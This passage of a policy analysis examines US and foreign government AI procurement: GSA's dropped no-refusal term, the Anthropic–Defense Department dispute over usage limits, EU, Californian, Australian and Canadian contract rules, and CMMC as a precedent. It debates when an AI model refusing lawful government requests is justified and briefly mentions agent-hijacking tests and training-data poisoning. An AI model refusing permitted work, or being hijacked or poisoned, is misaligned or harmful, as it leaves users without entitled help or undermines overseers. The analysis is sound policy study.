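The no-refusal term went further, because it applied to the model's behaviour. Its scope would have depended largely on the meaning of "discretionary". No general federal statute specifies which requests models must refuse, so nearly every trained refusal is discretionary in the ordinary sense. That includes a refusal to help with biological weapons, even if a government lab might want the help for lawful defensive research. It also includes the chatbot's refusal to decide a claim from half the documents. A caseworker in a hurry could have called that refusal a breach of contract, even though it protected the agency from a bad decision.

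The term was also hard to comply with. Developers can make a model refuse less, but they can't guarantee that it will never refuse a lawful request, because the model can't reliably tell from a request's text whether it is lawful. Under the draft's seven-day notice rule, a developer that retrained its model to comply might have had to tell the agency that the model's guardrails were weaker.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit alongside the American Civil Liberties Union. The Center worried that officials could still coerce vendors under GSA's final clause. That worry would have applied even more to the March draft, which would have given officials contractual grounds to demand an answer.

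GSA removed the no-refusal term in June. The final clause still overrides vendor policies that conflict with it, so a vendor that wants to keep a particular limit on use would be wise to have the agency agree to it in the order.

### Who should decide what a model may do?

The government's case starts from accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law and courts can stop an illegal programme, but nobody elected Anthropic. If every supplier could decide which lawful operations its product may support, the military would have to plan around the opinions of several companies, which could change with a new chief executive. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, criticised Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty this creates when a system is critical to a mission. Thayer's employer, the America First Policy Institute, is close to the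 administration, but the difficulty doesn't depend on its politics. Michael testified that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its prohibitions if the department called for permission in real time, an arrangement a commander could reasonably object to.

The department also denied wanting to do what Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to the radio station WFMD. If that was true, Anthropic's supporters could argue, the limits would have restricted the department very little. The department still had a legitimate reason to resist them, because even a promise not to do something illegal would let the company argue later about what the promise covers.

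The opposing case is that "lawful" is a weak standard for a new technology. Agencies can buy some location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. A model could combine millions of these records into profiles of individual people, while an analyst might read only a few hundred. Each purchase might be lawful even though no legislature approved the profiling. The law on autonomous weapons is also permissive. The 2023 version of the Defense Department's directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but didn't ban such weapons, and the department can rewrite its directives without Congress's approval.

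Another argument concerns reliability. A developer knows a good deal about where its model fails, and a legal right to use the model for targeting doesn't make the model better at telling a truck from a missile launcher. This argument is stronger than the one about gaps in the law because it doesn't require the company to overrule elected officials on policy. It is a claim about how well a product works, which the buyer can test.

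The fear that a supplier could switch off a critical system is a serious concern, but it doesn't justify an "any lawful use" term. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a Claude model once the department has deployed it, and the government eventually stopped relying on that argument. Where a supplier does run the model itself, a contract can address the risk without removing any safeguard. It can require the supplier to keep the service going during a dispute, let the agency test each update and keep the old version, and give the agency time to move to another vendor.

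It is harder to decide what should happen when the two sides can't agree. Both courts accepted that the department may buy from someone else. A designation also bars other contractors from using the company's product in their work for the department. Anthropic estimated that the original measures, including Hegseth's order to contractors, could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's argument for a rehearing, which is that the ruling leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. A smaller developer that saw this would probably drop its restrictions before being asked.

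### What a mandate could protect

A risk management mandate could most easily protect safeguards meant to prevent malfunction, since the agency and the vendor both want the system to work. It could bar agencies from requiring a vendor to disable such a safeguard until someone has tested the system without it and a named official has accepted the risk in writing. Testing could also have resolved part of the Anthropic dispute. If the disagreement is about whether Claude is reliable enough to select targets, the parties can agree on a test and an acceptable error rate, and the company no longer needs a permanent prohibition. That wouldn't satisfy people who object to autonomous weapons no matter how well the weapons work.

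Protection for trained refusals needs to allow more exceptions. A mandate could require developers to keep refusals for the most dangerous requests in the versions they sell to the public. It couldn't sensibly require the same refusals in every government version, because the CDC has to ask about pathogens and the military conducts cyber operations. Developers can make separate versions for such customers, as with Claude Gov. The mandate could require a record of which refusals the developer removed, who requested the removal and who may use that version. Without that record, an official could have a safeguard removed for one specialist team and later give the model to a whole department.

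A mandate would give the least protection to limits on how the government uses AI. Unlike risk management clauses, which bind the vendor, these limits bind the government, which can leave any it dislikes out of the contract. If the public wants firm limits on AI surveillance, Congress has to enact them. OMB's rules for high-impact AI restrain agencies in some ways, but they exempt national security systems, which were at the centre of the Anthropic dispute.

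A mandate would also help vendors defend their safeguards. GSA's March draft barred refusals based on discretionary policies, and a safeguard that the government requires is no longer discretionary. A vendor asked to remove it could cite the rule instead of defending its own values. How well this worked would depend on who wrote the rule, because an agency can waive its own clause much more easily than it can waive an act of Congress.

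Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Defense Department might cite a model's refusals as evidence of a supply chain risk, even if the developer trained them into the model to qualify for government work. A contract clause can't prevent this, because the power to exclude suppliers comes from a statute. Congress would have to amend the 2018 act so that a safeguard required by federal rules doesn't count as a risk.

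## What do other governments write into their AI contracts?

Several governments have drafted AI clauses that require more of vendors than GSA's does, but most let each buyer decide whether to use them. The mandatory rules usually apply to officials, as OMB's memoranda do, and require much less of vendors.

### The European Union's model clauses

A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published draft AI clauses in September 2023 and later revised them to match the EU's AI Act. Inside Privacy's *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* dates the revision to March 5, 2025, and calls the clauses non-binding. If a buyer attaches them to its contract, they bind the supplier like any other term. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk AI and a light version for everything else.

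The AI Act lists the high-risk uses, which include deciding who qualifies for public benefits. A European agency that bought the benefits chatbot to help decide claims would therefore use the full version. If the chatbot only answered questions about deadlines, the light version would probably be enough.

Article 2 of the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) requires the supplier to have a risk management system in place before delivery. The supplier must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must design out these risks as far as technically feasible and add controls for the rest. The supplier must continue this work throughout the contract and give the buyer each new version of the documentation.

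However, the supplier decides when the remaining risk is low enough, because the article only requires that risk to be "judged to be acceptable by the Supplier". A supplier might accept a chatbot that gives 3% of applicants the wrong deadline, even though those applicants would be the ones to lose money.

Article 2 also requires the supplier to test the system before delivery against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, and to do so in the buyer's environment if asked. GSA's clause has no such threshold. But the template leaves the accuracy figures for the buyer to fill in, and a buyer that writes "high accuracy" there will have little to enforce.

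Under Article 11, the supplier checks its own compliance before delivery. It must repeat the check after a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. As with GSA's guardrail notice, the supplier will usually be the first to judge whether a change is substantial.

The buyer's main protection against a lenient supplier is the audit right in Article 20. Once a year, and after any substantial modification, the buyer or an independent auditor may inspect the risk management system, interview staff and visit the supplier's premises. The buyer can publish the conclusions. If the supplier doesn't fix the defects by a reasonable deadline, it is automatically in default. The buyer pays the auditor and, unless the audit finds a breach, the supplier's reasonable costs. Because of this expense, a small town might hesitate to order an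 audit on suspicion alone.

The light version covers many of the same subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Model Contractual Clauses for procurement of non-high-risk AI systems*. The buyer is expected to customise it. In *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, a critique of the 2023 drafts, Sanchez-Graells predicted that most purchases would fall under the light version, with each buyer choosing its own clauses and standards. He also warned that if companies could assess for themselves whether a use was high-risk, some would decide it wasn't in order to avoid the stricter terms. His warning still applies, because the final AI Act lets a provider document that a listed use isn't high-risk in some cases, such as when the system performs a narrow procedural task.

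### What the AI Act adds

The model clauses bind only the supplier and contain no flow-down term. If the supplier built the chatbot on another company's model, it has to describe that model in its documentation, but the other company has no obligations to the agency under the clauses.

The AI Act regulates developers directly. Since August 2, 2025, companies that put new general-purpose models on the EU market have had to document them and tell firms that build on them what the models can and can't do. An American reseller would have to bargain for that information. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties.

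The Act demands more for models with "systemic risk", which it identifies mainly by the amount of computing used to train them. Their developers must:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce risks that could cause harm on a large scale
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and other cyberattacks.

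GSA's clause leaves out most of these duties. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. The office can demand documents and run its own evaluations. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

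The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as a chatbot that helps decide claims, were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as benefits decisions. Some systems that public authorities already use will have until August 2030. Until the duties apply, an agency that wants its supplier to test such a chatbot largely depends on its contract. The clauses will still be useful afterwards, because a regulator can't inspect every chatbot but an agency can audit its own.

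The Act doesn't cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it leaves European defence ministries with the same gap that OMB's memoranda leave for the Pentagon.

### California's fixed text

Since July 2024, the California Department of Technology's *Technology Letter 24-01* has required state bodies to complete a risk assessment for every generative AI tool they acquire. They must rate the tool low, moderate or high risk, and consult the department before awarding the contract if the rating is moderate or high.

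Under the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025), the state body that wants a tool rates the tool's risk, and a low rating spares that body both the consultation and the second half of the form. State bodies must submit a case at every risk level, and the department reserves the right to audit the low-risk ones, so it can catch ratings set low for convenience. But completed forms are confidential, so bidders and the public can't easily challenge them.

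California requires bidders to tell the state in writing if they plan to supply generative AI or use it to do the work. The California Department of General Services' *Chapter 2300*, part of the state's contracting manual, forbids officials to change the solicitation language that requires this disclosure. If the risk is moderate or high, the contract must include Special Provisions. The State of California's *GenAI disclosure and contract language* prohibits changes to those provisions without the state's approval.

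That is close to a mandatory clause as defined here, because a vendor can't rewrite the text. But although the manual requires the Special Provisions, it has each department's chief information officer apply them "on a case-by-case basis", which gives an official some say over when they apply.

In March 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26, which could add a condition on vendors themselves. It gave two departments until July 28 to recommend certifications in which vendors would attest to and explain their policies. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls the order "legally modest", since the departments only had to make recommendations. Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) adds that it lacks the force of law and doesn't tell agencies to revisit existing contracts. The certifications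 would also rely on vendors' own statements unless the state checked them.

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Neither law is a purchasing rule, but an agency could use the registry to find an assessor who doesn't work for the vendor.

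The state's newest proposals go beyond purchasing. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on November 18, recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. It also recommends letting the state order an emergency shutdown. Like the EU, California would handle the risks of the model itself through general law and leave the risks of a particular use to the contract. These are only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

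### The GovAI Coalition

A city has much less bargaining power than California. AI companies hesitated to answer when San José asked how their products handled privacy and data, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. Other agencies had the same trouble. About 50 of them met in November 2023 to form what became the GovAI Coalition, which published shared templates in March 2024.

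The templates include standard contract clauses and the AI FactSheet, a form on which a vendor describes its system. Carnegie Endowment (2024) considers both critical to reforming how governments buy AI, though one of its authors works for San José. The coalition also keeps a registry of completed forms. A vendor can answer the questions once for many customers, and a vendor that refuses risks losing business from more than one city.

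The best evidence on how this works comes from *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), for which Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues scored 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people who sell or buy such systems. By their count, the coalition has grown to more than 600 public bodies. The FactSheet form asks 23 open-ended questions, including how well the system performs.

Vendors were good at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score. But 22 got the lowest score on training data, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy. Vendors that gave numbers often didn't say what they had tested. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", from which a benefits agency could learn almost nothing about how well the product handles deadlines.

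The interviews suggest why. Many vendors treated the form as advertising, partly because the registry works as a searchable marketplace. They also worried about competitors and legal risk. Some buyers weren't looking for technical detail either, and one told the researchers, "I don't care about the programming". The coalition's review mostly checks forms for completeness, not accuracy.

The sample is small, and the researchers partnered with the coalition. But vendors that join a coalition for responsible AI are probably more open than average, so the results may make the industry look better than it is. Kuehnert and colleagues still see some value in using the form to start a conversation. One agency said a vendor had answered honestly because it "knew it wasn't a 'gotcha'". The researchers recommend following the form with tests or outside evaluation.

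These findings also complicate Kim and Kesari's proposal to make fact sheets a condition of award. Vendors already have to submit a FactSheet to join the coalition, yet more than half gave no results. California abolished its own vendor factsheet in 2025, according to the California Department of General Services' *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025). A mandatory form would need to require a specific test result, and someone would need the power to reject a blank answer.

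### Britain, Australia and Canada

The United Kingdom relies mostly on guidance. The Cabinet Office's Procurement Policy Note 017, from February 2025, gives buyers optional questions to ask bidders, such as whether they used AI to write their bid or will use it to deliver the service. The note doesn't require vendors to test anything. A separate government policy requires central departments to publish a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or interacts with people directly. The benefits chatbot would probably need a record, but the department would have to publish it, not the vendor.

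Australia has some of the most detailed clauses, in the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)*. The seller must report a suspected AI incident immediately, whereas GSA allows 72 hours even for a material violation of its clause. The system must have a "circuit-breaker" that lets the agency stop it at once. The seller must test and monitor the system to a government technical standard, and the agency may run its own tests. But the agency offers the template "as guidance only", and *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement* (Dawson, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) confirms that the government's AI clauses aren't mandatory. The template's whole section on risk management is also optional.

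The Australian template also leaves much of the work to the buyer. The seller needs approval to change the underlying model only if the new one would no longer meet the buyer's stated requirements. The template's examples of these requirements are the model's country of origin, its ownership and where data is held. An update from the same developer that weakened a safety filter might not need approval unless the buyer had listed the filter as a requirement. By contrast, the template's ban on products from the Chinese developer DeepSeek reflects a binding government security direction.

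Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied since 2019 and binds most federal departments, but not vendors. It covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, so it would apply to a chatbot that helps decide claims but not to one that edits a newsletter. The department must complete an impact assessment, which places the system on one of four levels, and publish the results. It must test for bias before launch and, at the higher levels, have qualified experts review the system. One requirement affects the contract, since a department that licenses proprietary software must keep the right to access and test it, including every released version. The directive exempts national security systems.

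### Who has to test, and who checks

| Instrument | Trigger | Legal force | Testing duty | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU clauses, full version | High-risk purchase, if the buyer adopts them | Optional; binding once signed | Supplier tests before delivery against preset thresholds | Supplier checks itself; buyer may audit |
| EU clauses, light version | Other AI purchase, if the buyer adopts them | Optional; binding once signed | Depends on the clauses chosen | Depends on the clauses chosen |
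| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Offering the model in the EU | Law | Developer evaluates the model, including adversarially | AI Office |
| California purchasing rules | Any generative AI purchase; more terms for moderate or high risk | Binds state bodies; vendors can't change the text | Buyer assesses risk before purchase | Technology department consults on higher risks and may audit low ratings |
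| GovAI FactSheet | Vendor joins, or a buyer asks for it | Voluntary unless a buyer requires it | None; asks for existing results | Coalition checks completeness |
| UK policy note | Central government purchase | Guidance with optional questions | None | Buyer reads the answers |
| Australian template | Buyer chooses to use it | Optional; binding once signed | Seller tests to a government standard | Buyer may test and audit |
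| Canadian directive | System makes or supports administrative decisions | Binds departments | Department tests for bias before launch | Published assessment; expert review at higher levels |

The optional templates are often well drafted, and the European audit right and the Australian circuit-breaker would both improve GSA's clause. But the templates rely on the buyer to choose the clauses, fill in the thresholds and persuade the vendor to sign. A vendor that knows a clause is optional can ask the buyer to drop it. The Federation of American Scientists puts the median value of more than 600 state AI contracts at about $1 million, and a contract that size gives a single agency little leverage over a frontier developer.

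Buying together would increase that leverage. States already use cooperative purchasing, in which one state negotiates a contract and others adopt it. A good testing clause would spread this way as easily as bad terms, which the federation warns can lock in many governments at once. None of the purchasing instruments in the table specifically requires anyone to find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. In Europe, that duty comes from the AI Act.

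## What happened when security requirements for contractors became mandatory?

Mandatory AI clauses are too new to show whether they change what vendors do. Cybersecurity is the closest test, because the Defense Department has had mandatory security requirements for its contractors for about ten years. For most of that time it let contractors attest to their own compliance. It then spent six years preparing to send in outside assessors, and suspended the plan in July 2026, four months before the main round of assessments was due to begin.

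### What self-assessment missed

Many defense contractors hold controlled unclassified information, which isn't secret but is restricted by the government, such as technical drawings of military equipment. NIST's Special Publication 800-171 sets 110 security requirements for protecting it. For example, a firm must encrypt the information when sending it and ask staff for more than a password when they log in. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the Defense Department has required these protections since 2016 through a clause in its contracts.

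At first, contractors only had to attest that they complied. In 2019, the department's Inspector General checked nine contractors and found that they were not meeting many of the requirements, including some of the most basic, according to *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A sample of nine is too small to show how common such failures were among the roughly 200,000 firms that supply the department. But these nine already had a contractual duty to comply, so the audit shows that a mandatory clause can fail badly when nobody checks compliance.

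Since late 2020, contractors have had to give the department a score between −203 and a perfect 110, which they usually calculate themselves. In August 2026, *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported that contractors doubted their own scores even as the scores reached a record high. The department can't tell from the scores alone whether security improved or marking became more generous.

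### The plan for outside assessors

The department responded to the 2019 audit with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). For most firms, CMMC changed who checks the existing security requirements but added no new ones.

| Level | Information the firm handles | Requirements | Assessor | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information about a federal contract | 15 | The firm, every year | Continues |
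| 2, self-assessed | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The firm, every three years | Continues |
| 2, certified | The same, if it is defense-related | 110 | An accredited private assessor, every three years | Suspended |
| 3 | The most critical of this information | 134 | The department's own assessors, every three years | Suspended |

To win a particular contract, a bidder had to hold the required CMMC level by the time of award. The requirement covered only the systems that handle the government's information, whereas an eligibility condition for frontier developers might also cover the rest of a developer's business.

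The launch was slow. In January 2020, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Rolls Out New Cyber Contracting Standards* (2020) described a plan to start with about ten programmes that year and cover all defense purchases from fiscal year 2026. Contractors objected to the cost and complexity, and the Defense Department announced a simpler version in November 2021. According to Schoemaker, the revision cut the number of firms that needed an outside assessment from 221,286 to 78,085.

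Two rules followed. The first created the programme and took effect in December 2024. The second, published the next September (Federal Register, 2025), put CMMC into contracts from November 10, 2025. The first phase relied mainly on self-assessment. The second phase, due on November 10, 2026, would have introduced certification by private assessors, and the department planned to finish the rollout two years later.

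Official estimates of the cost vary widely. Schoemaker cites the department's figures of about $14,300 a year for a firm that assesses itself and $37,000 for one that needs certification. The total came to about $4 billion a year, plus $10 million for the department. GAO estimates $4,042 to $117,768 per assessment, depending on the type. The Small Business Administration put the cost of certification at up to about $593,800 for a small firm, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

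The agencies may have counted different costs. The department's estimate left out the cost of putting the 110 protections in place because contractors were already required to have them. If the higher figure includes that cost, part of it is money that firms should have spent years earlier. The higher figure would then be weak evidence against outside assessment, though the expense would still be significant for a small machine shop.

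There was also a shortage of assessors. GAO counted 92 authorised assessment organisations in December 2025. To certify 78,085 firms every three years, each would have had to complete about 280 assessments a year, or more than five a week. The department hadn't documented what it would do if the private sector couldn't keep up. Officials told GAO that leaders could issue waivers, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the programme's purpose.

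The department's own staff were not ready either. The CMMC office wanted 70% of the relevant purchasing staff to take each of its training courses within a year of the launch. For the introductory course, that meant about 113,000 people. By September 2025, two months before the launch, 267 had finished it.

### The suspension of July 2026

On July 13, 2026, the department suspended the second phase and gave a task force 60 days to review the whole programme. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, cited "prohibitive compliance costs" for small businesses and said there were too few assessors to meet the November deadline, according to the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026). The department also wanted more suppliers, and considered CMMC "structurally incompatible" with expanding the defense industry quickly, according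 to Faegre Drinker's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Third-Party Audit Requirements* (2026). Industry executives had warned that the rule was driving small suppliers out of military work, Stone (2026) reported for Reuters in *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*.

The 110 requirements remain in force, along with the duty to report cyber incidents. Under the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*, officials may require only self-assessments for now. They must remove requirements for other assessments from open solicitations as soon as practicable, and from existing contracts before the next option period or in the next scheduled administrative change. The department still plans to have its own staff conduct some assessments.

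The Department of War's *Class Deviation* (2026) passed these instructions on to contracting officers in July. Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026) reports that a further deviation on September 3 directed them to remove every requirement for third-party assessment. It describes this as harder to reverse than the original suspension.

The review drew more than 1,100 responses. Davies said that over half of the respondents supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). That is unsurprising, since most contractors would rather not pay for an assessment. The request for comments was also one-sided. Its aim, as quoted by the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), was to "definitively reduce compliance and cost burdens" on smaller companies.

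Supporters of CMMC have interests of their own. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, told the department that its market-based approach is "the converse of bureaucracy". Katie Arrington, who helped launch CMMC in 2020 and later served as the department's chief information officer, opposed loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026).

By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but the outside assessments remained on hold. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) notes that officials had declined to rule out cancelling CMMC altogether.

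Whether the department could legally suspend the programme this way is disputed. Miles & Stockbridge's *DoD Suspends CMMC Third Party Certification, Orders 60-Day Review* (2026) argues that abolishing third-party assessment should require a new rulemaking. *Rulemaking by Memo*, by the lawyers McLaughlin and Rishikof (2026), predicts that even the suspension may not survive in court. In December a Florida assessment firm sued, alleging that the department had bypassed public rulemaking (*Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*, DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026).

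CMMC had gone through two full rulemakings, which should make a rule hard to repeal, but two memos stopped its most important part in a day. Congress had required a cybersecurity framework in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020, but that might not have helped much because, as Miles & Stockbridge points out, the act doesn't clearly define the role of third-party certification. If Congress wanted outside testing of AI models to survive a change of policy, it would have to require that testing explicitly in the statute.

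### Paying for a false score

With outside assessments suspended, the government depends more heavily on punishing firms that lie. Its main tool is the False Claims Act, which applies to anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money or a false statement that matters to such a claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a firm can't avoid liability by refusing to check whether its statements are true. The government can recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each claim. A private person who knows of the fraud, often an employee, can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps between 15% and 30% of the money recovered.

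Three settlements show how this works for cybersecurity:

- Aerojet Rocketdyne, a maker of rocket engines, paid $9 million in 2022. Its former head of cybersecurity, Brian Markus, had sued in 2015, alleging that it misled the government about its compliance. The company settled on the second day of the trial, and Markus received $2.61 million.
- MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, paid $4.6 million in 2025. It had reported a score of 104 in January 2021. A consultant told it in July 2022 that its real score was −142, but it didn't correct the record until June 2023, after the government had served it with a subpoena.
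- LogZone paid roughly $500,000 in June 2026. Washington Technology reports that it had given itself a nearly perfect score, which a department audit found to be wildly inaccurate.

*What Defense Contractors Should Know About DoD's Suspension of CMMC Phase 2* (Robinson, Jefcoat and colleagues, 2026) warns contractors that this liability continues during the suspension. The liability gives firms only a limited reason to be honest. Markus's case took seven years. Someone also has to discover a security gap before anyone can sue, and outside assessors would have discovered many more of them. And because the Act punishes only false statements, a firm that truthfully reports a very low security score may lose work but hasn't broken this law.

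The Act would be useful against AI vendors only if their contracts required statements that could be proved false. Suppose the benefits chatbot's vendor reports no leaks in 300 attempts when its own logs show 12. Prosecutors could build a case on that report much more easily than on a promise of "reasonable efforts" or a claim that the vendor's practices "align with" NIST's AI framework. OMB's instruction to label the "unbiased AI" terms as material would help show that a false statement mattered, although the Supreme Court held in 2016 that such a label doesn't settle the question.

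### FedRAMP: one approval for many agencies

A second, older government certification scheme did reach full operation. OMB created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in 2011 to check the security of cloud services, and GSA runs it. Under the traditional route, a cloud provider pays an accredited assessor to test its service against a long list of NIST controls. The list is longer for services whose failure would do more damage. An agency reviews the results and decides whether to authorise the service.

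| | CMMC | FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A contractor's own systems | A cloud service that agencies use |
| Delay | Suspended six years after its launch, before certification became a general requirement | Often more than a year for each service before 2025 |
| Cost | Official estimates from about $4,000 to $594,000 per firm | Estimates from tens of thousands of dollars to millions per service |
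| Reuse | One certification can serve a firm's other defense contracts | One set of results can serve every agency |

FedRAMP's main advantage is that agencies can reuse its security assessments. Since 2022 the law has required agencies to presume that an existing FedRAMP assessment is adequate. If the cloud company that hosts the benefits chatbot already has an authorisation, the benefits agency can rely on that assessment and check only its own setup, though it must still make its own decision to use the service. A small agency gets an expert assessment it could not have afforded alone, and the vendor doesn't have to repeat the same test for each agency.

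But the scheme was a bottleneck for years. A provider normally needed an agency to sponsor it, which favoured companies that already had government customers. FedRAMP authorised only about 350 services in its first 13 years. In 2025 GSA began replacing much of the paperwork with automated checks, and reported that its own reviews now took about five weeks instead of more than a year. It also started prioritising AI chatbots.

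FedRAMP examines how well a provider protects its service and the data in it, so an authorised chatbot could still be unsafe. An assessor could confirm that the benefits chatbot encrypts applicants' records without testing whether it gives them the correct filing deadline.

### Matching the checks to the risk

Two years before the suspension, Schoemaker argued mainly that outside audits are expensive, so the government should sort AI systems by risk and reserve audits for the categories that need them. CMMC's first version, by contrast, would have required outside assessments of nearly every contractor. The revised version still required them for tens of thousands of firms, more than the assessors could handle.

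He thought OMB's categories at the time, AI that affects safety and AI that affects rights, were too broad because they applied the same minimum rules to a robot arm that sorts goods on an assembly line and a system that guides a missile to its target. OMB has since merged the two categories into "high-impact AI", which is no narrower. He also pointed out that before a contract could require compliance with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, NIST would have to revise it or write a new standard that an assessor could apply.

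Schoemaker proposes using private assessors because the government lacks skilled staff, but he would leave final approval to officials. He also wants training for the people who write and manage the contracts. CMMC's training produced only 267 graduates, which suggests that training is easy to neglect.

He is more optimistic about what purchasing power can do. He argues that companies often extend the practices they adopt for government work to their commercial business, and that federal buying helped make NIST's cybersecurity framework a standard used around the world. That is evidence that firms will adopt a standard on paper, but the 2019 audit is a reason to doubt that such adoption shows much about their security.

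Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) looked at a wider set of cases for the research organisation RAND. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, they compared seven American security regimes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts. They concluded that an effective regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. Where one of these is weak, fewer firms comply and more gaps appear. They add that requirements should be proportionate to a firm's risk and capacity, and that regulators should involve the firms affected.

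CMMC fits this account well. Its requirements were clear, and the department could enforce them by refusing to award a contract. Verification was the weak element, because the department had left it to a private market that was too small. George Mason University's *CMMC Phase 2 Delay* (2026) similarly warns that an unclear or capacity-constrained rule can cause "procurement friction without proportional security benefit".

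Mitch and colleagues also sketch how a FedRAMP-style scheme could work for AI. GSA would authorise developers as well as their products for federal use. A developer would submit a security plan, undergo an outside assessment and face periodic audits, with stricter standards for more sensitive work. GSA could suspend or revoke the authorisation. This is close to an eligibility condition, though it covers only security and not a model's other risks.

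The researchers rate the scheme as medium for the security it would achieve, the likelihood of compliance and the burden on industry. They rate a law covering every high-risk developer as high for security and compliance, but say it would burden industry more. These ratings are judgments, not measurements, but the reasoning is plausible, since developers can give up federal customers if the government makes the scheme too strict. Small suppliers' complaints about CMMC suggest that the threat of leaving can work even when the buyer is the Pentagon.

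### Section 1513: security rules for military AI

Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Defense Department to extend this approach to the AI it acquires by developing a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards. The framework must cover threats such as malicious insiders, poisoned training data, tampering, and model theft. It should give priority to the most capable systems, which hostile governments would most like to steal.

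The department must then change its contracting rules so that the framework binds companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under an agreement with the department. A developer that sells only through a reseller might therefore not be covered unless the department adds a flow-down term. Congress also wants the requirements to reflect the level of risk, and the department has to weigh the security benefits against the costs and slower development.

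Section 1513 would fill one of the gaps in GSA's clause by protecting model weights from theft, but it doesn't require dangerous-capability tests either.

The act called for a status report to Congress by mid-June 2026, but there was little public sign of a finished framework or contract clause by early December. The suspension of CMMC has probably made the work harder, because the act tells the department to build on existing schemes and names CMMC as an example. If the department built on CMMC today, an AI developer with valuable weights to protect would assess its own security, as defense contractors did before the 2019 audit.

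### Where the comparison fails

An assessor can check whether a contractor requires its staff to use multi-factor authentication, and another competent assessor would usually reach the same answer. NIST could write 110 such requirements because security specialists had broadly agreed on good practice. Nobody has a comparable list for frontier models. Researchers disagree about which capabilities are too dangerous to release, how to measure them and how much protection is enough. Test results also depend on the tester, as the US AI Safety Institute's agent-hijacking tests showed.

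A certificate for model safety would therefore mean less than a CMMC certificate. An assessor could confirm that a developer ran the tests it had promised, recorded the results and followed its own release rules. This would catch a developer that skipped its tests, but a developer could still pass with weak tests and lenient rules.

Fixed standards and certificates can also go out of date. NIST published a third revision of SP 800-171 in May 2024, but in July 2026 the department was still holding contractors to the second. That delay is tolerable for password rules, but an equally old standard for frontier models would predate most of the capabilities that now worry people. A three-year certificate also makes little sense when a developer may replace its model several times a year. Davies has criticised CMMC for relying too much on assessments at a single point in time, and that criticism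 would apply more strongly to AI.

In other ways, requirements would be easier to impose on AI developers. There are only a handful of frontier developers and none is a small business, so the complaints that brought down CMMC's second phase would carry less weight. Assessors would be harder to find, since few people outside the developers can test for dangerous capabilities, but the government would need dozens rather than thousands.

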